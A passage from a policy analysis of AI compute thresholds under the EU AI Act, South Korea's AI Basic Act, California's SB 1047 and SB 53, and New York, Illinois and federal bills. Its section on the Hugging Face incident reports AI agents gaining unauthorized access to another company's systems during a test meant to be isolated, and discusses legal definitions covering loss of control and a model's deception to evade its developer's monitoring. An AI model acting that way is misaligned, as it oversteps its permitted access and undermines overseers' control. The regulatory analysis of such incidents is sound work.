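The Omnibus may also have accidentally blocked additions to the list for now. Legislators postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives December 2, 2027 as the earliest date on which it applies. On a literal reading, the Commission cannot add a use before then, although it still has to review the list every year. Lawyers could argue that Article 97 grants the power to add uses from August 2024. The Commission has not tested this because it has not proposed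 any additions.

### Certainty and new uses

Defenders of a closed list can argue that it lets many companies easily tell that they aren't covered. A firm that makes spam filters or video games can read the eight headings and find that none applies. Under a general test such as "poses a significant risk to fundamental rights", the same firm might need a lawyer to work out whether it was covered.

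Companies near the boundary get less certainty. Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026, but in May the Commission issued only a draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Classification is hardest for providers of general-purpose systems, because one chatbot can write poems, grade essays and rank job applicants. According to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*, the provider must describe the possible uses and assess each one, and cannot avoid high-risk classification by adding a disclaimer.

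General-purpose AI is also the best evidence that a list can miss something important. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares that proposal with the versions approved by the Council in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. The Council extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used for a high-risk purpose. Parliament, voting half a year after ChatGPT's release, wanted separate duties for the underlying models. Negotiators added the tier for models with systemic risk, with its 10^25 threshold, in the final negotiations in December 2023.

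If the Act had passed in its 2021 form, the Commission could not have closed this gap by delegated act, because it could have added only particular uses within the listed areas, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. Legislators were able to correct the omission because they were still negotiating the Act when general-purpose models came into wide use.

However, the list still worked fairly well after the same change. The employment entry covers language models used to filter job applications, although nobody was selling such a product when the Commission drafted that entry. A list of uses can keep working after the technology changes, as long as people keep using AI for the same purposes. It fails when the danger comes from the model's general abilities or from a purpose that nobody thought to list.

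Companion chatbots may be an example of the second kind. The Commission can propose a new area at any time, but it does not have to consider one until its August 2028 report. If it waited until then and legislators moved as quickly as they did on the Omnibus, the new area would become law in the spring of 2029.

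## South Korea: a number set by presidential decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024. The Act sets safety duties for the largest AI systems and uses training compute to determine which systems are covered, but it leaves the compute threshold to the government. On January 21, 2026, one day before the Act took effect, the President signed a decree setting the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

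### The Act and the decree

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates Article 32, which covers any AI system whose "cumulative amount of computation for learning" reaches the standard set by presidential decree. A company that provides such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents. The company must report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who sets out the details in a public notice. Article 32 does not limit how high or low the standard may be, give a purpose for changing it, or require anyone to review it.

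Under Article 24 of the decree, a system must meet three criteria to be in the tier. It must reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art AI technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The US government's International Trade Administration lists the same three criteria in its guidance for exporters.

The two extra conditions only exclude models that the compute threshold would otherwise cover. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP by outdated methods could be exempt, and one that was state of the art at its release might later drop out of the tier. But Article 32 gives nobody the power to designate a strong model below the threshold. It would therefore impose no duties for the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, assuming that the ministry counts computation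 as Anthropic does.

Lawyers could question whether the government had the power to add these conditions. Korea's constitution allows the President to issue decrees on matters that an Act specifically delegates, and Article 32 delegates only a level of computation. On a strict reading, the duties should apply to every system above that level. The government could reply that it could lawfully have chosen a higher number, which would have exempted even more systems. The question may never reach a court, because Korean courts review a decree only when a case depends on it, and the companies that benefit have no reason to sue.

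### Notices and guidelines

The ministry can change its own notices and guidelines without going to the cabinet. Its draft safety notice covered reporting deadlines and ways to measure cumulative compute, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. As in the EU, the counting method could determine the tier of a model near the threshold. The guideline on the safety duties came from the country's AI Safety Institute, and Park finds the guideline's requirements broad and ambiguous.

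The ministry has already used guidelines to change who has duties under another part of the Act, which covers "high-impact" AI, a category based on how people use a system. Suppose one company develops hiring software, a second resells it and a third uses it to choose among job applicants. Under the EU's Act, the developer and the employer both have duties, which protect the applicants. The Korean guidelines classify the employer as a "user", so the duties fall on the developer and the reseller and mainly protect the employer. Park thinks this misreads the Act, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The ministry also interprets "high-impact" so narrowly that, by its own account, few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify.

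The government can also widen this tier more easily than the European Commission can widen the EU's. The Act names ten areas, including energy, medical devices and student assessment. A presidential decree may add others that significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights, according to the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The government could add companion chatbots for teenagers by decree if it judged their effects serious enough, while adding them to the EU's tier might require a new law.

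### How the government changes a decree

The number can change in five steps:

1. The ministry drafts an amendment and consults other ministries.
2. It publishes the draft for public comment, normally for at least 40 days.
3. Officials review the regulatory burden, and the Ministry of Government Legislation checks the legal text.
4. The vice-ministers consider the draft, followed by the cabinet.
5. The President signs the decree, and the government publishes it.

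The government has gone through this process twice for the AI Basic Act. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) gives the dates for the first decree. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) gives those for the amendment, including a planned start of July 21.

| Stage | First decree | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | November 12, 2025 | May 21, 2026 |
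| Comments close | December 22, 2025 | June 19, 2026 |
| In force | January 22, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
| Time from notice to force | 71 days | 61 days |

The first decree took much longer to prepare than these dates suggest. The ministry announced work on it in January 2025 and released a draft that September, two months before the formal notice. Changing one number should take less work, although someone would still have to justify the new one.

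Two months is short even compared with the pace of AI progress. At the central estimate for 2012–2023, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by about 16 percent in that time. The original Act took far longer to pass. Lawmakers had introduced a bill by July 2021, but it lapsed when that Assembly's term ended, and its successor passed only in December 2024.

Unlike the European Parliament and the Council, which can veto a delegated act, the National Assembly cannot veto a decree. Under the National Assembly Act, the ministry must send the responsible committee both the draft and the finished decree. If the committee thinks the decree conflicts with the Act it implements, the full Assembly can vote to send its findings to the government. The government must respond, but it can refuse to change the decree if it gives reasons. In 2015 the Assembly passed a bill to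 make such objections harder to ignore, but the President vetoed it. Lawmakers who want to overrule the government on the compute threshold therefore have to amend the Act that the decree implements, perhaps by writing in their own number.

Assembly members can also apply pressure informally. The chair of the Assembly's science committee told the ministry to use the decree to tighten the labelling of AI-generated content. As a result, companies that use a machine-readable label must also give at least one visible or audible notice. This was faster than passing a law, but it depended on the ministry's cooperation.

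### Why the government chose 10^26

In September 2025 the ministry said that no Korean or foreign model had yet reached 10^26 but that some soon would, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. By outside estimates, Grok 3 had passed that level in February. The ministry may have been waiting for developers to confirm their totals.

For early 2026, Park cites Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, but calls such figures speculative. No Korean model had reached the compute threshold. Only a few American models therefore seem to have met it when the Act took effect, and it is unclear how many of them also met the other two conditions.

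The Ministry of Science and ICT gave foreign practice and advances in AI as its reasons for the number. Its announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cited the American figure of 10^26 and noted that the EU used 10^25 and California 10^26. In September, officials had traced the number to a US national security memorandum. The number had little force in American law then, and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until September 29.

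Using the American number is practical because a company that tracks its compute for California can reuse much of that work in South Korea. But the Americans had set that number two years earlier, and the Korean announcement offered no evidence of its own about what models at that level could do. The government had an extra year to choose a number because the decision was delegated to it. As far as its published reasons show, it spent little of that time testing whether 10^26 was still a good choice.

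A threshold of 10^26 also leaves Korean developers far more room than 10^25 would have. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token would reach 10^25 after training on about 42 trillion tokens, but would need about 420 trillion to reach 10^26. The Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, not far below the first figure. The ministry did not mention this advantage, though it said it had focused on promoting AI rather than regulating it.

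### Light penalties and complaints from both sides

The ministry can order a company to correct or suspend a violation, but the Act caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first would come no earlier than late January 2027. During that time it will investigate only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Companies do not need approval before they release a model. In August 2026 Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that Korea had no procedure for checking models before release, although the AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 that were already released.

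The draft decree drew two opposing complaints when the ministry published it, which the newspaper Hankyung summed up as "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness" (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). Civil society groups objected that the rules did too little to protect the people whom AI systems affect. Min also thought the law was weaker than it looked, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, objected instead to the transparency duties, the impact assessments and the process for deciding which systems are high-impact.

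Some critics did object to the compute threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, called compute an unreliable predictor of risk and asked the Assembly to remove it from Article 32. Park wants the government to reconsider the 10^26 threshold because models can now gain so much from computation during use. A decree could lower the threshold, but only the Assembly could replace training compute with a different measure.

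### What changed in 2026

The May amendment concerned matters such as public procurement, venture funding and help for people who have difficulty using AI. None of the changes Shin & Kim list affects the compute threshold. The accompanying amendments to the Act took effect on July 21, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between June 22 and August 3, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, proposed by ten lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. That could cover dangerous models below the 10^26 threshold.

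The presidential council on AI strategy has also asked the ministry to prepare amendments to the Act on the protection of affected people, the division of duties among companies and the transparency rules, but not on the compute threshold. In November the council decided that the government should generally amend existing laws, including the AI Basic Act, before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

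### Pressure on a movable line

The government can loosen the law without the Assembly, as it did with the fines. In April 2025 Hwang Jeonga, a member of the science committee, introduced a bill to delay enforcement by three years. The bill failed to win support in the committee, and the ministry denied that it had decided on such a delay. The ministry then gave companies a shorter reprieve from fines on its own authority. The presidential council had first considered delaying or amending the Act, but called the need to consult the Assembly one of the practical obstacles.

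Most of the ministry's other choices also made the law less demanding, including its narrow reading of "high-impact" and its exclusion of employers and other business users. The labelling rule is an exception, and Park describes the requirements for frontier systems as rigorous. The ministry had less reason to soften the frontier requirements because they applied to so few companies.

South Korea's President cannot repeal Article 32 in a day, the way President Trump repealed the American order. Raising the number to 10^30 by decree would have nearly the same effect as repeal, though a court might find that it defeated the purpose of the Act. An increase to 10^27 would be much harder to challenge, because the Act contains no explanation of what the number is supposed to achieve.

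The government could lower the number just as quickly, but it would probably meet more resistance. A cut to 10^25 would put new duties on American companies, and Park notes that Seoul weighs their views carefully because of the alliance and possible trade disputes. It might also reach Korean developers, including some the government is funding to build national models. If one of them approached 10^26, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is also trying to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, would decide whether to propose a higher number.

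## California: from a number an agency could reset to a fixed number with yearly advice

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let a state agency reset the bill's compute threshold every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which fixes the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires a state department to advise legislators each year on whether to change it.

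### Two drafts that aged in opposite directions

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of "covered models" to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

The April draft, available as the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computation that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

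This alternative test set the threshold at a fixed level of ability. As algorithms improved, developers would need fewer operations to reach that level, so the threshold in operations would fall without anyone amending the law. At the central estimate of past efficiency gains, a model trained in 2027 with about 4.6 × 10^24 operations would match the 2024 model and be covered. A relative threshold instead rises with the frontier and stops covering older models. The April test would have kept every model with the 2024 level of ability in the tier, however many companies could build one.

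Start-ups and open-source developers disliked that prospect. They would also have had to predict benchmark results before training. The draft excused a model if its developer made a "positive safety determination", which required reasonably ruling out that the model was dangerous. This resembled the rebuttal procedure in the EU's AI Act, except that the developer would have decided for itself whether its model qualified. A later draft renamed this a "limited duty exemption", and the final bill dropped it.

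In June Wiener removed the performance test and added a cost floor. To be covered, a model now had to both use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. Wiener could then assure small companies that the bill did not apply to them. But the floor also reversed how the law's coverage would change over time. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a model must use more of them to be covered.

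If a chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 71 million chip-hours. The table shows where the threshold would fall at different rental prices, using the bill's figure of 10^26 operations and a lower figure of 10^25.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Line if the compute figure is 10^26 | Line if the compute figure is 10^25 |
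|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $286 million | 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| $2.00 | $143 million | 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | $71 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $36 million | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

Once the price falls below about $1.40, the cost floor sets the threshold and the compute figure has no effect. The bill adjusted the $100 million for inflation, which would have raised the threshold slightly more.

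### The power to reset the number

The final bill also let officials change the compute figure. According to the California Legislature's summary of a late draft, the Government Operations Agency had to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation. The board's nine members would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, as well as experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

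The agency had to make the thresholds reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and apply them to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. The bill therefore gave officials criteria for changing the thresholds, which neither the 2023 American order nor South Korea's Act did.

However, the agency could change only the amounts of computation, one for original training and one for fine-tuning an existing covered model. Only the Legislature could change the cost floors of $100 million and $10 million. As the last column of the table shows, this limited how far the agency could lower the line. If computing cost $1 per chip-hour, cutting the figure from 10^26 to 10^25 would have had no effect. Officials could have raised the line as high as their instructions allowed, but if dangerous abilities became cheap, they could not have extended the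 law to models that cost less than the floors to train.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also provided for delay. If the agency had adopted no regulation by the start of 2027, whether because it was running late or because its board could not agree, the original definition and its 2024 number would have stayed in force until it did.

### The veto

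Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, after heavy lobbying that included an appeal from eight of California's members of Congress. In his veto message, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict requirements to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

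Newsom thought the threshold covered both too little and too much. The power to reset the number would not have resolved either objection. Yet a year later he signed a law with the same figure, 10^26. That law's much lighter duties partly explain why he changed his mind, but they do not address the concern about small, dangerous models.

### What the governor's experts advised

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. Their June 2025 report, by Bommasani and colleagues, compares four kinds of threshold. A threshold can be based on the developer (for example, its number of employees), the money or computation used to make the model, tests of the model itself, or the model's effects (for example, its number of commercial users).

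The report generally advises against thresholds based on company size alone. It recommends computation over other measures of cost, but advises legislators to combine it with another measure for most purposes. Risk evaluations and evidence of real effects are closer to what a safety law is meant to address, but both are hard to use because a regulator has to wait for the evaluation or the effect, and people have to agree on how to measure it.

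This advice helps explain the structure of SB 53, which combines computation with revenue. But the report did not settle who should have final authority to change a threshold. Legislators decided that in the summer of 2025, while negotiating the bill.

### SB 53

In July 2025, SB 53 still let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law could keep up with technology, according to an analysis by California Assembly staff. By September, legislators had removed that power. The September analysis lists the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

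SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It has two tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained a "frontier model" with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It must publish information about each new frontier model when it releases it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

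The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other important changes a developer makes to an earlier model. But the definition does not mention computation used to generate artificial training text, which the EU counts unless the text is public. If a model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and its training text took another 1.6 × 10^26 to generate, it could be a frontier model under the EU's way of counting but not under California's.

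A company becomes a frontier developer only if it itself uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model with a small amount of extra training does not become one. One model above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but most of its duties concern only its frontier models. If its best model is below the threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases apparently were, SB 53 does not require the company to publish a report on that model or to report incidents involving it.

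The California Legislature knew that the threshold might miss dangerous models. Its findings in *California SB 53* (2025) say that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

The four versions gave control of the line to different people:

| Text | Where the line was | How it could move |
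|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | 10^26, or similar performance | Down automatically, as algorithms improved |
| SB 1047, final text | 10^26 and $100 million | An agency could reset the compute figure by 2027, with a board's approval |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Definition of "large developer" | The Attorney General could update it by regulation |
| SB 53, as signed | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for stricter duties | Only by a new law, with yearly advice |

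### The yearly advice

Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by January 1, 2027, the same deadline by which SB 1047 would have required a new regulation. When announcing SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) presented these yearly recommendations under the heading "Responsiveness". But the department can only send its report to the Legislature, which does not have to debate it, vote on it or reply.

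The law gives each definition a purpose. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. The California Department of Technology lists five factors that it must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, and it must follow a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53
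- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether companies can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three favor computation over performance tests, which need a finished model. But the definition is meant to cover frontier models, and computation alone no longer identifies them reliably. If the department lowered the threshold to 10^25, it would cover more of the best recent models, but also many that are far from the frontier. Spending on AI research might be a better compromise, since companies know their budgets in advance and auditors can check them, though it would also cover companies that spend heavily and achieve little.

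The first factor may be less useful than it looks, because governments have been borrowing this number from each other. If the department counts South Korea's threshold as independent support for California's, it will partly be relying on California's own choice of number.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), treats updating as essential to its defense of compute thresholds. A legislature that adopts a threshold without an effective way to update it has therefore accepted only part of the paper's argument. SB 53 sets up a regular process for finding out whether its number is wrong, but changing the number takes as long as passing any other law.

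The department's task is, however, broader in one respect than the power SB 1047 would have given an agency. Although the department can only give advice, it may recommend replacing computation with another measure or dropping the revenue condition. The agency could only have set new amounts of computation.

The department collected public comments until June 1, 2026. A state register, the State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August, and in early December the deadline is still about four weeks away. The comment period closed seven weeks before the most important test of the law so far and half a year before McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models, so commenters could not consider either, though the department still can.

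### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Yet it looked like the kind of incident that legislators wanted companies to report.

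"Threshold" is an unfortunate word here, because it suggests that the model was too small. The better explanation is in the definition of a critical safety incident. Under the law, printed as the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, an event counts if it is one of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
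- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The incident fits the third description best, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But that description requires death or injury, and nobody was reported hurt, so it did not apply. The second description requires harm on a far larger scale. The fourth requires no injury, and a lawyer could have argued that it applied. That argument would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, what the test was for, and how much the event showed about the risk of a catastrophe. The company makes these judgments first, when it decides whether to report.

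Newsom's response supports this reading. In September he asked for a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover recent events at "large frontier developers", the law's term for companies in its upper tier. If the law had excluded the incident because the model used too little computation, a wider definition would not have helped, because the law would still count only incidents involving frontier models. The harm requirement was enough to exclude the incident even if the model was far above 10^26.

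Neither updating mechanism that California considered would have corrected this. The Department of Technology reviews three definitions, and "critical safety incident" is not one of them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change only the compute figures. But SB 1047's own definition of an incident covered cases in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or in which technical controls failed critically, provided that this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It did not require anyone to be hurt. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. There is a good case for that view on this point, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much the incident had increased the risk.

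Attorney General Rob Bonta took another route in November, when he sued OpenAI under state laws against public nuisances and deception (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. "Public nuisance" is an old, open-ended standard, so the state does not have to prove that a model used a certain amount of computation or that anyone was injured. But the state must persuade a judge, which could take years, and other companies will not know until then what the standard requires of them.

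### The state's response

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes on at least four subjects: placing independent auditors inside AI companies, verifying their safety documents, creating a way to shut down frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. The order did not mention the compute threshold.

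The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its main proposals would let the state set safety standards, require independent testing, order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Neither the official summary nor the list of recommendations in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) includes a change to the 10^26 threshold.

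One proposal could still make the threshold less important. The Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says that all AI companies should have to follow the state's baseline standards. If legislators took "all" literally, a company could no longer avoid the standards by using less computation. Legislators would then have to decide whether a start-up with ten employees should face the same testing as OpenAI, the question the threshold was meant to settle. But "all" may mean only the companies that SB 53 already covers.

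If legislators keep 10^26 and add these powers, the threshold will matter much more than it does now. Companies near it would have a stronger reason to stay below it, and the much stronger protections would not cover any dangerous model that falls below it.

A week before the state's report, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on implementing SB 53. It describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad policies by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way out because the law makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use when writing later laws. It also lists the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

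That is a good reason to start with modest duties, but it makes the threshold more important. If the law is meant to collect evidence about the most capable models and some of them fall below the threshold, the evidence will have gaps where legislators most need it. The definition of an incident matters for the same reason. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that companies report. If the definition excludes an event as serious as the one at Hugging Face, a short summary will not be evidence that the year was safe.

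### A commission with its own threshold

Proposed ballot measure 25-0034 would have gone further than either bill. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (Attorney General of California, 2026) describes a new AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members. Companies would have had to submit safety plans to the commission and notify it before expanding what their systems could do.

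The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists several signs of a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training with more than 10^26 operations. The commission could have adjusted the operations threshold. A company also had to have systems above a capability threshold, which the commission would have set. Officials could therefore have changed both the number and what it measures, a power the California Report said someone should have.

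The measure does not appear to have qualified for the November 2026 ballot. If voters had passed it, the Legislature would have needed their approval to amend it, unless the measure itself allowed amendments without a vote. An unelected commission could then have changed the threshold more easily than the Legislature could.

### How long a change would take

The new legislature meets on December 7, 2026. Xavier Becerra, who was elected governor in November, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. In California, an ordinary law passed in one year usually takes effect on January 1 of the next. SB 53, for example, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. An amendment passed in 2027 would therefore take effect on January 1, 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI announced the incident.

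Legislators can go faster with an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of each house. They still normally can't act on a bill until 31 days after it is introduced. If the two houses agreed on a text by the spring, the change could apply about eight to eleven months after the incident.

The same timetable would apply to the compute threshold. At the central estimate for 2012–2023, algorithms improve about 4.4-fold in 17 months, so an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 2.3 × 10^25 by the time the new threshold applied. An agency would also need time to change the number. California's rules normally require 45 days of public comment, then a legal review of up to 30 working days, and most new regulations take effect on one of four dates a year. SB 1047 would also have required the board's approval. Six months is a reasonable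 guess for a simple change, and by then the same ability would take about 6 × 10^25 operations.

So an agency might save about a year, which is useful but less than one might expect from comparing a regulation with a statute. It would also have to want to act. The European Commission has had a similar power since 2024 and has not used it.

### Is advice enough?

Legislators have some good reasons to keep control of the threshold. Changing it determines which companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. A company that starts planning a large model in 2026 can also be fairly sure which threshold will apply when it finishes training. And officials given the power to change a threshold do not always use it well. The administrations that controlled supercomputer exports kept raising their limits on weak evidence, and the Federal Reserve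 loosened its rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size.

But the Legislature can also fail to act, and advice puts only slightly more pressure on it. GAO repeatedly criticized the supercomputer limits in its published reviews, yet the higher limits stayed in force. The Department of Technology is in a weaker position than GAO in one respect, because it mainly looks after the state government's own computer systems and has no long record of examining AI models. A fixed number also provides less stability than it seems to. It gives a company certainty about its legal duties, but the set of models those duties cover still changes every time someone finds a better way to train.

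The Legislature could keep control of the number while allowing it to change without a new law. For example, it could let the department's recommended number take effect after a year unless legislators passed a law to stop it. Companies would have a year's notice, and an outdated number would no longer stay in force just because legislators hadn't acted. Limiting how far the number could move at once would protect companies from a sudden tenfold cut, and requiring the department to publish its evidence would make it harder to raise the number as a favor to industry.

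The events of 2026 show that California can respond quickly when a failure is public. Newsom ordered a review within two months of OpenAI's announcement and had recommendations two months later. But that review followed headlines about an incident that the law had failed to count. A strong model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations produces no such headlines. SB 53 doesn't require its developer to publish a report, and unless the company volunteers the figure, state officials will not know that the model fell below the threshold.

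## New York, Illinois and the federal bills

New York and Illinois have adopted California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the two main bills in the House of Representatives use it too. These were the three states with laws on frontier AI when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared state laws in October. A shared threshold saves companies work, but it also means that a model below it, such as one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, falls outside all three state laws, however capable it is.

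### How New York came to use California's definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The original text covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost more than $5 million.

The second test covered much smaller models than the first. At $2 per chip-hour, with the chips from the SB 1047 example, $5 million pays for about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, almost 30 times fewer than 10^26. New York's legislators thus partly answered one of the main objections to compute thresholds, that a small model can get its abilities from a large one.

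Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Removing the cost floor broadens the act's coverage because the threshold no longer rises as computing gets cheaper, while removing the distillation clause narrows it because a distilled model is now covered only if it passes 10^26 itself.

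The amended law puts a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight and lets it issue regulations to carry out the law. The office may be able to clarify how companies should count operations, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. New York's highest court drew a similar limit in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted under its broad power over public health, after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on restrictions of their own.

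Illinois's SB 315 uses the same 10^26 threshold but also requires companies above it to undergo outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York dropped that requirement from their own bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals have failed while modest ones close to industry practice have passed, so Illinois is something of an exception. The added requirement also gives companies more reason to stay just below the threshold, although it identifies dangerous models no better in Illinois than in California.

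### Who could move a federal line

Congress has been considering the same 10^26 threshold since at least 2024. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) reproduces a bill that set this threshold and required the Commerce Department to recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, kept that arrangement in their first proposal, the June 2026 discussion draft of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would recommend new definitions to Congress every year from 2028. The Secretary of Commerce could issue regulations on many other subjects, including how companies assess catastrophic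 risk, but the draft does not mention changing the definition of a frontier model. These provisions would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Seven weeks later the two introduced a bill that does let an official change the number. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had six sponsors from both parties when it went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could change the compute threshold by regulation, but only upward. The same applies to the amounts of money that define its two higher tiers:

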